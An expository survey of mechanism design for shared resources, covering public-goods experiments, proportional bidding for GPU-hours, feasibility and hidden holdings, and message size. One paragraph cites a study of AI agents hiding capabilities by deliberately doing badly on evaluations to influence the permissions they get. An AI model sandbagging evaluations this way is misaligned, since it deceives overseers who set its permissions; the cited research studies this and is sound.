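Healy tested five mechanisms with the same valuations: voluntary contributions, an equal split of the cost, Groves–Ledyard with γ = 100, Walker and VCG. Four groups of five Caltech students played each mechanism for 50 rounds. Each student knew only their own valuation but had a calculator that showed what they would earn from any combination of messages.

Healy compared models in which subjects reply to a simple average of the last one to ten rounds. The five-round average described the choices best, and it was more accurate overall than the Nash equilibrium. A version that gave recent rounds more weight fitted slightly better still. The subjects' behaviour mostly followed the stability theory:

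- Under voluntary contributions, subjects converged close to the equilibrium, in which they provide far too little.
- Under the equal split, they provided too much and did not settle down.
- Under Groves–Ledyard, they converged close to the efficient equilibrium.
- Under Walker's mechanism, they did not converge.

The results for Walker's mechanism are the most striking, because its equilibrium guarantees that nobody loses. Healy's efficiency measure counts the money subjects start with, so a group that provides nothing scores 71%. In 38 of the 50 rounds, average efficiency under Walker's mechanism was not significantly above 71%, and in four it was significantly below. The average level of provision was often close to the optimum, but the level varied too much for the average to mean much. Healy found that play in this five-person design is also unstable when players respond to an average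 of recent rounds, for every number of rounds he considered.

VCG was the most efficient, although subjects reported both of their private numbers truthfully only 54% of the time, and in none of the 200 rounds did all five do so. Many false reports were harmless, because a subject could misstate both numbers in a way that led to the same level and the same payoff. Half of the untruthful reports lay within 1.3 degrees of the line of these equally good reports, measured as an angle from the honest report. Healy also describes an experiment by Timothy Cason and co-authors in which each subject had only one private number and honesty was strictly best, and 81% of pairs reported truthfully.

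This is encouraging for VCG, but in Healy's design VCG collected unusually little excess money, and its equilibrium efficiency was above 99%. Healy warns that different valuations could change the results, and that subjects might be less honest if honesty wasted more money.

### Walker, Kim and Chen compared

Van Essen and colleagues tested the three Lindahl mechanisms with the valuations of our running example. Nine groups of three students at the University of Arizona played each mechanism for 40 rounds. Each student knew only their own valuation, stayed in the same group, and had a profit calculator. Requests had to lie between −5 and 15. Chen's mechanism used α = 21 and δ = 8. At the end, the experimenters drew one round at random and paid each student six cents for every unit of profit they made in that round.

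| Average over the last 20 rounds | Walker | Kim | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of each request from equilibrium | 4.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Distance of the level from 9 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Share of the possible surplus of 243 | 26% | 77% | 78% |
| Distance of each bill from the Lindahl bill | 97 | 30 | 408 |
| Participants worse off than with no public good | 29% | 5% | 40% |
| Budget surplus or deficit | 0 | 48 | 971 |

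Subjects using Chen's mechanism sent the requests closest to equilibrium, as the theory suggests. But small errors led to huge payments, as in the calculation above. The average budget imbalance was about five times the surplus from the public good, and 70% of the imbalances in the last 30 rounds were larger than the maximum surplus. Only 2% of the imbalances under Kim's mechanism were that large.

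Van Essen and colleagues count any budget imbalance as a cost, because either the participants lose the money or someone else must supply it. On that basis, Kim's mechanism produced a net gain of about 140 per round, and Chen's produced a large loss. Walker's mechanism avoided this cost because its budget balanced, but its surplus was only about 63.

Nine more groups used Chen's mechanism with lower parameters, α = 9 and δ = 3, the smallest values that keep it supermodular. Their imbalances were generally 10% to 30% smaller than with the higher parameters, but 68% of them still exceeded the maximum surplus, and the requests and levels were further from equilibrium. An operator could reasonably prefer Kim's mechanism to one with stronger guarantees of convergence, because the cost of being out of equilibrium matters as well as the time spent there.

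Even Kim's mechanism did not bring subjects all the way to the equilibrium. Requests in Kim's and Chen's mechanisms stopped getting closer to it over the last ten rounds, and none of the three mechanisms converged to the Lindahl bills. Van Essen and Walker later called the experimental record of public-goods mechanisms "mixed at best". They argued that designers should also judge a mechanism by its outcomes out of equilibrium, since users will rarely be exactly in equilibrium.

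### What small groups of students can show

Subjects in Healy's experiment and in the comparison of the Walker, Kim and Chen mechanisms did not know one another's valuations. The results are therefore good evidence that people can get close to a Nash equilibrium by trial and error, without the shared knowledge that the theory often assumes. They are also good evidence that instability matters in practice, because Walker's mechanism failed across different valuations, group sizes and universities.

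The samples are small, however. Members of a group react to one another, so a group of five that plays 50 rounds provides one independent observation of how a group behaves, not 250. Four or nine groups per mechanism are enough to reveal a difference as large as that between Walker's mechanism and Kim's, but a moderate difference could easily go undetected. Experiments with groups of three or five also cannot settle Muench and Walker's objection about very large groups.

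The task was also easier in the laboratory than it would be for teams that share a model. Each subject knew what every level was worth to them, and their valuation stayed the same throughout. A real team has to estimate what each level is worth, and its needs may change within the 10 or 20 rounds that the Arizona subjects took to settle down. The experimenters also chose quadratic valuations and paid subjects in money, so they imposed quasi-linear utility instead of testing it. Subjects could not leave the group or discuss their messages, whereas separate firms could do both.

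Software might do better than students because it would make fewer careless mistakes, but programs that reply only to the last round might do worse. They would follow the unstable paths in the table above exactly, whereas students who averaged over past rounds dampened the swings. An operator whose users send messages through software therefore has even more reason to check the slopes before choosing a mechanism.

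## Dividing a limited capacity by demand and price messages

Hurwicz's market version divides a fixed stock, such as a cluster's GPU-hours, by letting traders set one another's prices. Engineers have since adapted the idea to systems with many separate limits, only some of which matter at any time. Chremos and Malikopoulos survey applications of mechanism design in communication networks, power grids, transport and security systems.

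Suppose three teams share 12 GPU-hours a day. Team i values x hours at a_i x − x²/2, where a is 10, 8 and 6, so its marginal value, the value of one more hour, is a_i − x. If the hours were free, the teams would ask for 24 in total. The total value is greatest when all three marginal values are equal. When the teams use all 12 hours, their marginal values add up to 24 − 12 = 12, so each must be 4. The best shares are then 6, 4 and 2 hours, with a total value of 76.

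### Kelly's proportional bidding

In 1997 the mathematician Frank Kelly proposed a rule under which each user submits only one number, the amount of money it will pay. Each user then gets a share of the capacity equal to its share of the total bids. If three teams bid 24, 16 and 8 for 12 hours of capacity, the bids total 48, so the price is 4 per hour and the teams get 6, 4 and 2 hours. According to *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources* (2015), several distributed systems have used this rule to allocate computing resources.

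Kelly showed that the rule leads to the best division if every user takes the price as given. Users are unlikely to do this when there are only three teams. If team 1 bids 15 instead of 24, it gets 4.6 hours instead of 6, but its net gain rises from 18 to 20.5. At the bid of 24, the price is 4 per hour, but an extra hour costs team 1 about 8 because a higher bid also raises the price of the six hours it already gets.

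*Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* (Johari and Tsitsiklis, 2004) studies users who foresee this effect. In equilibrium, a user's marginal value times the fraction of the capacity that goes to others equals the price. A user with half the capacity therefore stops buying when another hour is still worth twice the price, whereas a very small user buys until another hour is worth little more than the price. In the example, the price falls to about 2.6 and the teams get 5.31, 4.05 and 2.64 hours. The total value is 75.55, which is 0.6% below the maximum.

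### A loss of at most a quarter

Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that the loss never exceeds 25% of the maximum value, provided that each user's value is concave, increasing and not negative when the user receives nothing. Their proof first replaces each value curve with a straight line that has the same slope as the curve at the equilibrium. The equilibrium depends only on those slopes, so the replacement does not change it, and the percentage loss cannot fall. The worst case therefore occurs when every user's marginal value is constant.

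Now let the capacity be 1, and suppose the user with the highest marginal value, also 1, gets a share s. The equilibrium condition makes the price 1 − s. The loss is greatest when a very large number of small users split the rest, and their marginal values are then also about 1 − s. The total value is

s + (1 − s)²,

compared with 1 if the first user got everything. This is smallest at s = ½, where it equals ¾.

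A cluster would come close to this worst case if one team valued every hour at 10 and thousands of small users valued every hour at 5. The large team should get all the hours but would buy only half of them. With many users of similar size, the loss almost disappears. If the example had ten copies of each team and 120 hours, the loss would be less than 0.01%, and an operator could reasonably use Kelly's rule without considering alternatives.

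If the operator can add capacity at a rising cost, the largest possible loss of surplus is slightly higher, at about 34%, according to a sequel, *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game: The Case of Elastic Supply*.

When teams bid separately for several resources, there may be no equilibrium. Suppose each GPU-hour also uses one of 20 units of network capacity. If anyone pays for the network, at least one team gets more of it than it can use, and that team could lower its bid. If nobody pays, any team could claim the whole network with a tiny bid, so neither case is an equilibrium. Johari and Tsitsiklis restore an equilibrium by letting users request a resource without payment when nobody else pays for it, and the 25% limit then holds for networks too.

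### A request and a price

A richer game can remove the loss altogether. In the version by Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2014), in *Generalized Proportional Allocation Mechanism Design for Unicast Service on the Internet*, each team sends a request for hours and a price, p_i, neither of which may be negative. The operator multiplies all the requests by the same factor so that they fit the capacity, and team i gets x_i hours. It pays

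t_i = P_i x_i + (p_i − P_i)² + ηP_i(p_i − P_i)(C − X),

where P_i is the average of the prices the other teams name, C is the capacity, X is the total use and η is a small positive number. With several resources, each team names a price for every resource it uses and pays the sum of these charges.

The first two terms work as in Hurwicz's market version. The other teams set the price each team pays, and the penalty for disagreeing leads all the teams to name the same price.

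The third term stops the teams from putting a price on capacity that nobody needs. In the example with 12 GPU-hours and 20 units of network, 8 units of network are idle. Suppose every team names a network price of 1 and η is 0.1. If one team names 0.6 instead, it pays a penalty of 0.16 for disagreeing but saves 0.32 through the third term. Every team has this incentive to undercut the others until the network price reaches zero.

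### Matching the equilibrium to the social optimum

At the best division, each resource has a *shadow price*, the rate at which total value rises as capacity is added. In the example, the shadow price of GPU time is 4 because a small fraction of an extra hour would add 4 times that fraction to the total value, whichever team got it. Five conditions determine the best division, and each has a counterpart in the game.

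| Condition for the best division | Counterpart in the game |
|---|---|
| Total use does not exceed capacity | The operator scales the requests to fit |
| The shadow price is not negative | Teams may not name negative prices |
| The shadow price is zero if capacity is left over | Otherwise a team could gain by naming a lower price |
| A team that gets hours has a marginal value equal to the shadow price | Otherwise it would request more or fewer hours |
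| A team that gets no hours has a marginal value no higher than the shadow price | Otherwise it would request some |

If a job uses several resources, its marginal value must equal the sum of their prices. When valuations are strictly concave, only one division meets all the conditions. Every equilibrium of the game therefore produces that division, as full implementation requires. In the example, all three teams name a price of 4 and request hours in the ratio 6 : 4 : 2.

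The scaling rule could have spoiled this result when only one team requests anything, because plain scaling gives that team the whole capacity however little it asks for. Suppose team 1's a were 16 and every team named a price of 9. Teams 2 and 3 would not want any hours at that price, so team 1 would get all 12. It would prefer seven, but would still gain 12 by taking them all. The total value would be 120, while the best division, 10, 2 and 0, is worth 124. Sinha and Anastasopoulos prevent this by giving a lone requester slightly less than the full capacity, by an amount that depends on its request. Team 1 could then choose to take only seven hours, and the idle capacity would push the price down.

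The matching argument holds only at an equilibrium, which the teams would again have to find by repeated adjustment. Sinha and Anastasopoulos consider this a weak defence of Nash equilibrium, and they call the teams' ignorance of one another's valuations a serious problem for the entire line of research.

### Returning the money

In equilibrium the teams pay 24, 16 and 8 for their hours, a total of 48. An outside owner of the cluster could keep this money. If the teams own the cluster together, they will want the money back.

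Refunding a third of the operator's revenue to each team would give every team a reason to name a higher price. If team 1 names 4.5 instead of 4, the price for teams 2 and 3 rises by 0.25. They use six hours between them, so revenue rises by 1.5 and team 1's refund by 0.5, while its penalty for disagreeing is only 0.25. The other two teams have the same kind of incentive, so each team would want to name a price above the average of the other two. They cannot all do so at once, so no equilibrium exists.

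Each team's refund must therefore depend only on the other teams' messages. One simple rule refunds team i the value of a third of the capacity at the other teams' average price, P_i, which comes to 4P_i. When every team names a price of 4, each refund is 16.

| Team | GPU-hours | Value | Payment for hours | Refund | Net payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a = 10) | 6 | 42 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 34 |
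| 2 (a = 8) | 4 | 24 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 24 |
| 3 (a = 6) | 2 | 10 | 8 | 16 | −8 | 18 |
| Total | 12 | 76 | 48 | 48 | 0 | 76 |

The outcome is the same as if each team owned four hours and team 3 sold two of them to team 1. No team can lose in equilibrium, because it could request nothing and still collect 16. The operator must therefore control who may join, because a fourth team with no use for GPUs could request nothing and collect 12, with the price still at 4.

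Sinha and Anastasopoulos use a different refund, based on how many hours the other teams get. In the example, it gives net payments of 12, 0 and −12. The refund depends on the factor by which the operator scaled the requests, and a team's own request affects that factor. Each team therefore sends a third number, its estimate of the factor, and pays a penalty if the estimate is wrong. The operator calculates each team's refund from the other teams' estimates. Both refunds lead to the same division of the hours, so the owners can choose the one they think is fairer. Both balance the budget in equilibrium, but generally not while the teams are still adjusting.

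### From bandwidth auctions to a corrected proof

These games developed from the problem of sharing internet links among users who each have their own data stream and a fixed route. Ledyard, who co-authored the 1977 tax, worked on this problem with Stoenescu. Their paper *A Pricing Mechanism which Implements in Nash Equilibria a Rate Allocation Problem* (2006) presented a pricing rule that stays efficient when users act strategically.

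*An Efficient Mechanism for Network Bandwidth Auction*, by Rahul Jain and Jean Walrand, is closer to VCG. Each buyer states only the most it wants and a price per unit, rather than a whole valuation function, and pays for the harm that its bid does to the others according to their bids. This is simple, but it has several equilibria and not all of them are efficient. In the GPU example, suppose team 1 bids for 10 hours and team 2 for two, both at 100 per hour, and team 3 bids for nothing. Neither bidder pays, because neither prevents the other from getting what it asked for. Team 3 would have to pay 100 for an hour worth less than 6 to it. The teams could stay at this allocation, with a total value of 64 instead of 76. *An efficient Nash-implementation mechanism for network resource allocation* (Jain and Walrand, 2010) continued this work.

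In *An Efficient Game Form for Unicast Service Provisioning*, Kakhbod and Teneketzis (2009) sought a mechanism for networks of any shape that achieves full implementation, individual rationality and a balanced budget even off equilibrium. Each user names a request and a price for every link on its route. To balance the budget off equilibrium, the mechanism uses a long formula to add transfers that depend, for each user, only on other users' messages. These transfers cannot balance the budget on a link with two users, for the same reason that VCG could not refund its excess to two teams. In that case, the network manager assigns the imbalance to a randomly chosen user who does not use the link.

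In 2013 Kakhbod and Teneketzis published a correction, with a new tax and a new proof, because the original tax was not differentiable in the allocations. The matching argument requires a differentiable tax, because a team equates its marginal value with the price only if a slightly larger request leads to a slightly larger bill.

Kakhbod and Teneketzis describe a penalty that is zero while the requests fit within capacity and enormous as soon as they exceed it. With this penalty, the teams can get stuck at an allocation that loses value. For example, they could request 7, 3 and 2 hours and all name a price of 3. Team 2 would pay 3 for a fourth hour, which is worth 4.5 to it, but requesting it would trigger the penalty. No team can gain by changing its message, and the total value is 75 instead of 76. The allocation is feasible and the prices agree, so an operator would see no sign of a problem.

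### When some users share what others compete for

Kakhbod's thesis extends the approach to power allocation in wireless networks and to multicast. In power allocation, every transmission interferes with others, and the problem resembles a public good problem. In multicast, several users receive the same content at different qualities, and each link carries only the highest quality that any of them needs.

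Computing has similar cases. Suppose teams 1 and 2 can both use the output of one job, so together they need only as many hours as the larger of their two requests. The best plan is then to run their job for eight hours and give team 3 four hours, which raises the total value from 76 to 96. This split is best because another hour on the shared job would be worth 2 to team 1 and nothing to team 2, and another hour for team 3 would also be worth 2.

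*Distributed Mechanism Design for Network Resource Allocation Problems* (Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos, 2019) states the general condition that all groups face the same price for a resource, as in a market, and that the members' personal prices within each group add up to that price, as under Lindahl's scheme. Team 1 therefore pays 2 per hour and team 2 pays nothing. This brings back free riding, because a member that does not need the group's highest level contributes nothing towards it. *Mechanism design for resource allocation in networks with intergroup competition* (Sinha and Anastasopoulos, 2013) constructs a game that reaches the best allocation in every equilibrium despite this incentive.

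### Payment rules from matrix inequalities

All these designers wrote down a payment formula and then proved that it worked. Garjani, Shokri and Kebriaei (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Mechanism Design with Stochastic Dynamic Stability*, try to derive the formula from the properties it should have. Agents again send requests and prices, and the operator gives them what they request. The payment may be any sum of three kinds of term: products of two prices, products of a price and a request, and multiples of single prices. The designer chooses the coefficients.

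Each desired property becomes a condition on the coefficients:

- **Unique equilibrium:** Each agent's utility must be concave in its own message. In addition, when the designer collects the effects of all agents' messages on one another's incentives in a matrix, the matrix plus its transpose must be negative definite, with a margin to spare.
- **Efficiency:** When all agents name the same price, the cost of another unit must be a positive multiple of that price. The terms that multiply an agent's own price by another price must cancel, which leaves a charge for pricing unused capacity.
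- **Budget balance:** Terms in one agent's payment must offset the matching terms in the others' payments, and fixed multiples of the prices must return the revenue.
- **Individual rationality:** The coefficients must have signs which ensure that an agent pays nothing, or receives money, if it requests nothing at the common price.

The first condition is a *linear matrix inequality*, a constraint that standard optimisation software can handle. The designer must also know a lower limit, α, on how quickly marginal values fall. In the GPU example, α is 1.

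Garjani and colleagues' solution is an explicit payment rule. In the three-team example, team i pays 1.5P_i − 0.5p_i for another hour, which equals 4 when every team names a price of 4. The rule produces the best shares of 6, 4 and 2 hours, with net payments of 14, 0 and −14.

However, the conditions cannot all hold at once, because the uniqueness condition requires a quadratic expression to be strictly negative for every joint change in the messages, and the efficiency condition makes that expression zero when all prices rise by the same amount. The equilibrium in the GPU example is still unique. If the requests fall short of 12, every team that names a positive price wants its price to be below the others' average, and if they exceed 12, every team wants its price to be above it. Neither is possible, so the requests must add up to 12 and the prices must agree.

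The failure of individual rationality is more serious. The explicit rule breaks one of the sign conditions, so a team can lose money by taking part. Suppose team 1's a is 60 instead of 10. It should get all 12 hours, which are worth 648 to it, and the equilibrium price is 48. The rule charges it 672, so it would have done better to stay out. With the simpler refund of a third of the capacity at the others' average price, team 1 would pay 384 and gain 264. Computing payment rules from a list of properties is still an attractive idea, but this list needs to be corrected before an operator relies on it.

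### Learning from noisy values

Garjani and colleagues also allow for agents that do not know exactly what an allocation is worth to them. An agent observes random samples of its satisfaction, and its valuation is their long-run average. In each round of their algorithm:

1. The manager announces the totals of all requests and all prices.
2. Each agent estimates its valuation by averaging a batch of samples, and finds its best message given the totals. In doing so, it counts a large change from its previous message as a cost.
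3. It moves only part of the way from its old message to the new one.

The proof assumes that the adjustment never moves two sets of messages further apart, a weaker requirement than contraction. Partial steps then lead to the equilibrium if the batches grow fast enough for the sampling errors to vanish. Garjani and colleagues report that the assumption holds for some quadratic valuations if the cost of changing a message is high enough.

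The algorithm was tested in a simulation of electric-car drivers in Sioux Falls, South Dakota. The road network has 24 nodes, six of which are charging stations, and 76 road segments. Each of 50 drivers needs between 20 and 70 kWh and chooses stations and a route together. Each station can supply between 259 and 593 kWh, at 8.4 to 12.4 cents per kWh, and the roads also have limited capacity. Travel times and electricity prices vary randomly by up to 20% in either direction.

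The distance from the best allocation fell to a ten-millionth of its starting value within 400 rounds. The payments eventually summed to zero, and no driver was worse off than if they had stayed out. Charges were higher at stations 2 and 6, where electricity is cheapest and supply smallest, and lower at station 1. Moving a fifth of the way to the new message in each round worked better than moving half or four fifths, because small steps average out more of the noise.

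These results are good evidence that the algorithm can handle many resources at once when its assumptions hold. The simulated drivers all had quadratic valuations and followed the algorithm exactly, so the test could not show whether people or firms would want to follow it. The absence of losses is also only limited reassurance, because the 50 drivers had similar needs and the test did not come close to the case in which one user takes nearly everything.

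The number of samples required may be the greatest practical obstacle. If the batch starts at one sample and grows by a factor of 1/0.96 per round, each driver needs about 12 million samples in round 400. A computer can draw these from a known distribution with little computation. A team that learns what GPU time is worth by running experiments could complete only the first few dozen rounds, when a batch contains fewer than ten samples, and would have to accept a rougher answer.

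## Infeasible allocations and limits on what agents can say

In equilibrium, a price of 4 keeps the three teams' requests within the cluster's 12 GPU-hours. But the operator has to hand out hours in every round, including the early rounds, when the requests exceed that limit.

### Outcomes that nobody can carry out

*Feasible Nash Implementation of Social Choice* (Hurwicz, Maskin and Postlewaite, 1995) distinguishes between balance and individual feasibility. An allocation *balances* if the amounts people receive add up to the amount that exists. It is *individually feasible* if nobody has to hand over more than they have. In the textbook market, an auctioneer calls out prices until supply meets demand, so the allocations at earlier prices don't balance. Many early message games satisfy balance but violate individual feasibility.

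Bochet notes that the market games of Hurwicz and Schmeidler can leave an agent with a negative quantity. In the simple version described earlier, each team owned six units, and its trade was its own proposal minus the average of the others'. If the teams propose 3, −5 and 4, team 2 has to sell 8.5 units, which leaves it with −2.5.

Public-good rules have the same weakness. In Van Essen and colleagues' experiment, each student could request any amount from −5 to 15, so the level could be anywhere from −15 to 45. Profits can be calculated for a negative level in an experiment, but an operator can't train a model with −15 units of compute. The rules can also produce bills that a team can't pay. Under Walker's rule, for example, messages of 5, 1 and 6 result in a charge of 108 for team 1, whatever its budget.

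Sinha and Anastasopoulos argue that allocations in networks must be feasible even off equilibrium. A network link cannot exceed its capacity even briefly, so teams can learn the equilibrium through repeated play only if every allocation along the way is feasible.

### Scaling requests in proportion

They repair this by multiplying all the requests by the same factor. Requests of 10, 8 and 6 add up to twice the capacity, so the operator halves them and gives the teams 5, 4 and 3 hours. This division is worth 75, only 1 less than the best one. Scaling also works upwards, so requests of 3, 2 and 1 become 6, 4 and 2.

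Scaling alone gives teams an incentive to exaggerate their requests. If hours were free and team 3 asked for 12 instead of 6, it would get 4.8 hours instead of 3, and the other teams would soon exaggerate too. With a cap of 100 on requests, all three would ask for 100 and get four hours each, for a total value of 72. The demand-and-price game removes this incentive by charging each team for the hours it receives.

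With several resources, the operator calculates a factor for each and multiplies every request by the smallest. Suppose two clusters have 12 hours each, and requests total 24 hours on the first and 6 on the second. Both clusters' requests are halved, so teams on the second get three hours between them and nine go unused. These teams can correct this by requesting more, but they have to adjust their requests to congestion on a cluster they do not use.

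The special rule for a lone requester means that a team's allocation can rise when a second team asks for a small amount of time. A team that is the only one to ask for r hours gets 12r/(r + 1), so asking for 1.4 hours gets it seven. If a second team then asks for 0.01 hours, ordinary scaling applies again and the first team's allocation jumps to 11.9. Sinha and Anastasopoulos avoid this case by assuming that at least two groups use every resource at the best division.

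A rule without such jumps is *continuous*, meaning that small changes in the messages always lead to small changes in the outcome. When a rule has jumps, a rounding error or a slightly wrong estimate can cause a large loss. Jumps also mislead teams that learn by making small changes and watching the results, because a team close to a jump sees no sign of it.

### Tian's limit on the level

Tian (1993), in *Implementing Lindahl Allocations by a Withholding Mechanism*, keeps a public-good mechanism feasible and continuous by restricting the level. For one public good, each team sends four numbers:

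- an amount to add to the level or subtract from it
- a number that affects the other teams' prices
- the budget it claims to have, which cannot exceed its true budget
- the fraction of every team's claimed budget that should be left unspent

As in Walker's mechanism, no team can affect its own price, and the prices add up to the cost of a unit. The operator applies the smallest fraction that any team names. It then adds up the amounts and provides the total, or the nearest non-negative level that every team can afford.

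Suppose each of our three teams has a budget of 100, the smallest fraction is 0.05, and the prices are 4, −2 and 10. Team 3 can spend 95, so the highest permitted level is 9.5. If the amounts total 12, the operator provides 9.5 units and the bills are 38, −19 and 95, which add up to the cost of 114. If the amounts total −15, it provides nothing. The level rises with the total until it reaches 9.5 and then stays there, so it never jumps.

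Below the limit, each team faces the same incentives as under any Lindahl mechanism, but at the limit, a small change in a team's amount has no effect. Team 1 wants nine units at its price of 4. Since the total is 12, it would have to cut its amount by three, and cutting it by one would change nothing. A program that calculates its best reply would find the larger cut, but a team that experiments with small changes might decide that its message does not matter.

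The fraction stops the limit from creating bad equilibria. A team that wants a higher level than the limit allows can always name a smaller fraction, because the fraction has no minimum above zero. An operator who set a minimum would lose this guarantee, although in the example a minimum of 0.05 would still allow the best level of nine.

Tian assumes that everyone prefers any outcome that leaves them some money to any outcome that leaves them none. Quasi-linear utility violates this assumption, but the example still works because each team's budget exceeds its Lindahl bill. With a budget of 80, team 3 could not pay its bill of 90, and the Lindahl rule would have the same problem at the boundary as the market rule. Tian also excludes groups of two, citing a 1987 proof by Kwan and Nakamura that no balanced and continuous mechanism can implement the Lindahl rule for two agents.

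### Teams that hide their GPUs

The operator of a pooled cluster may not know how many GPU-hours each team could contribute. Suppose team 1 owns two of the 12 hours, team 2 owns four and team 3 owns six. The operator asks each team how many hours it has and sets the price at which demand equals the reported total. If every team reports honestly, the price is 4. Team 3 sells four hours for 16 and keeps two that are worth 10 to it, for a total of 26.

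If team 3 reports only three hours and secretly uses the other three, the price rises to 4.5. The team earns 13.5 from its sales and gets 13.5 in value from the hidden hours, so its total rises to 27. The group's value from all 12 hours falls from 76 to 75.25.

A team can even earn more by destroying some of its hours. If team 3 had ten hours and no use for any of them, selling them all would push the price down to 1 and earn 10. If it switched off four hours' worth of GPUs and sold the other six, the price would be 3 and it would earn 18.

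Hurwicz and colleagues prove that a mechanism can guarantee feasible allocations only if the messages available to an agent depend on what it owns. Suppose some set of messages requires team 3 to hand over four hours. If a team with only three hours could send team 3's message while the others kept theirs the same, the operator would have promised the others an hour that did not exist. The poorer team must therefore be unable to send that message. The argument does not depend on how the agents play, so it applies to both dominant strategies and Nash equilibrium.

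They suggest that agents should have to put the goods they claim on the table. An agent can then hide or destroy what it has, but it cannot show what it lacks. In their game, every team reports the holdings of all the teams, and the operator pools the hours that the teams have put on the table:

1. If all the reports agree, the operator applies the chosen rule to them.
2. If a team shows more than every other team said it had, it takes the whole pool. If several teams do so, they split the pool equally.
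3. Otherwise, each team's share of the pool depends on how much the *other* teams disagree about one another's holdings.

Suppose all three teams say that team 3 has three hours. Team 3 can then reveal all six of its hours and take the whole pool of 12, so the false agreement cannot last. Suppose instead that teams 1 and 2 report truthfully and team 3 claims three hours. Teams 1 and 2 agree about each other, so team 3's share is zero and it ends up with only the three hours it hid.

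This game assumes that the designer knows the agents' preferences. Hurwicz and colleagues combine it with a game like Maskin's when the designer knows neither preferences nor holdings. With at least three agents who always want more of every good, and some technical conditions, their results for rules that pick a single outcome are:

- **If agents can hide goods and use them later,** a rule can be implemented exactly when it is monotonic and leaves nobody worse off than if they had kept their own goods. An agent can hide nearly everything, so no rule can push it below that point.
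- **If agents can only destroy goods,** monotonicity is enough as long as the rule never leaves an agent with nothing. An agent that destroys its goods has nothing to fall back on, so the operator can ask more of it.

Team 3 values its six hours at 18 and an equal share of four hours at 16. The operator can impose equal division without compensating Team 3 if unreported GPUs have to stay switched off, but not if the team can use them secretly. Detecting secret use therefore gives the operator more rules to choose from, even if it never finds out how many GPUs a team owns.

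However, a small change in a report can cause a large change in the outcome. If everyone else reports that team 3 has six hours and team 3 reports 5.99, it loses everything except the 0.01 hours it hid. Tian criticises these jumps and also the length of the messages, in which each agent must report what everyone else owns.

Tian's mechanisms of 1989 and 1991 are continuous and require each agent to report only its own holdings, but they assume that somebody destroys whatever the agents do not report. Under the 1993 mechanism described above, agents may keep and use their unreported holdings. If team 3 has a budget of 100, claims 96 and pays 90, it keeps 10, including the 4 it did not report. Its claim affects only the limit on the level, so the team gains nothing by understating its budget and need not report it truthfully even in equilibrium. The budget could also be a stock of GPU-hours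 that the team contributes to training. According to Tian, a 1990 mechanism by Hong for market allocations is also feasible, balanced and continuous.

All these designs require the operator to check claims, and Hurwicz and colleagues note that agents may have to prove not only that a resource exists but that they own it. Otherwise, two teams could show the same rented GPUs on different days. Asking all the teams to connect their machines at once would prevent this, but proving that a machine did the work assigned to it is harder.

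*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies the same asymmetry to AI agents, which can hide a capability by deliberately doing badly on an evaluation but cannot fake one they lack. In its model, a designer sets an agent's permissions based on its evaluation. When more capable agents are less biased, the designer does as well as if they knew the agent's capability and bias, but the evaluation is no help when more capable agents are more biased.

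### How short messages can be

Economists usually measure the size of a mechanism's messages by their *dimension*, which is how many independent numbers the agents send in total. This count means little without some restriction on how agents encode information, because a team could pack a request for 5.27 hours and a price of 4.13 into the single number 54.2173 by alternating the digits. Under this code, a tiny change in the message from 53.9999 to 54.0000 would cut the request from 5.99 hours to 5. Theorists therefore count dimensions only for mechanisms without such jumps.

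Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter made this idea precise in 1974 and asked how many numbers an operator must announce so that each agent can check the proposal against its own preferences alone. For the 12 GPU-hours, a price and two of the shares are enough, because the third share follows from the capacity. Each team then checks whether its marginal value equals the price. Mount and Reiter showed that, with n agents, the minimum needed to match a competitive market's allocation is n numbers for each good other than money.

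Sato's result that Lindahl allocations need at least one number per agent has a similar basis. Suppose the same messages were an equilibrium both when the teams' A's are 22, 16 and 28 and when they are 24, 14 and 28. Whether a team is content with its message depends only on its own A and the messages, so the messages would also be an equilibrium for 24, 16 and 28. But the best level is then 9.33, and the same messages would still produce a level of nine. Different sets of A's therefore require different messages, and telling them apart takes three numbers.

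This argument uses only the level, not the bills, so it applies to any mechanism that always finds the best level. Walker's mechanism and the Groves–Ledyard mechanism both reach the minimum.

For private goods, Stefan Reichelstein and Reiter proved in 1988 that implementing market allocations in Nash equilibrium takes a larger message space than checking them does. Three numbers are too few in the example because, with only three, every set of messages in some range would have to be an equilibrium for some valuations, so no team's message could affect the price that team pays. All the teams in a market pay the same price, so no message could affect it and it could never change. This problem does not arise under a Lindahl scheme, where a team's message cannot affect its own price but can raise a second team's price and lower a third's.

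The three teams therefore need at least four numbers between them to divide the GPU-hours. Sinha and Anastasopoulos's demand-and-price game uses six, or nine with their refund. In their version for groups that share a resource, each agent submits one request and two prices per resource, plus one more number for the refund. In the much larger game of Hurwicz and colleagues, 100 teams sharing four types of hardware would each report 400 numbers, or 40,000 in all.

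Software can easily send 400 numbers, so the difficulty is knowing what the other 99 teams own. The shortest message is also not always the best. In Kim's mechanism each team sends a second number, which makes it much more stable than Walker's, and that improvement seems well worth the longer message.

### Rounding to a grid

In theory, agents can send any number, but a real form accepts only a limited number of decimal places. Swarthout and Walker (2007), in *Discrete Implementation of the Groves-Ledyard Mechanism*, give an example with a single, efficient equilibrium when agents can send any number. When messages are discrete, the example often has vastly more equilibria, many of them far from efficient.

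The three-team example behaves in the same way when γ is high. Suppose γ is 100 and teams may send only whole numbers from 0 to 10. If all three send 0, the operator trains no model and nobody gains anything. If team 3 sent 1 instead, this would produce one unit worth 27 to it, but it would pay 4 as its share of the cost and a penalty of 33.3, so it would lose 10.3. The teams therefore stay at zero. If team 3 could send 0.1, the penalty would be 0.33 and the team would gain about 2.

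| Number that all three teams send | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 21 |
| Surplus | 0 | 135 | 216 | 243 | 216 | 135 | 0 | −189 |

All eight columns are equilibria. In the last, the teams jointly lose 189, yet no team can do better by changing only its own number. At γ = 6, the only equilibrium is still 3, 2 and 4, even with whole numbers.

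A team keeps its message if its ideal message is less than half a step away. Adding up the three teams' conditions shows that the level in an equilibrium can miss the optimum by at most

(step/2)(1 + γ/3).

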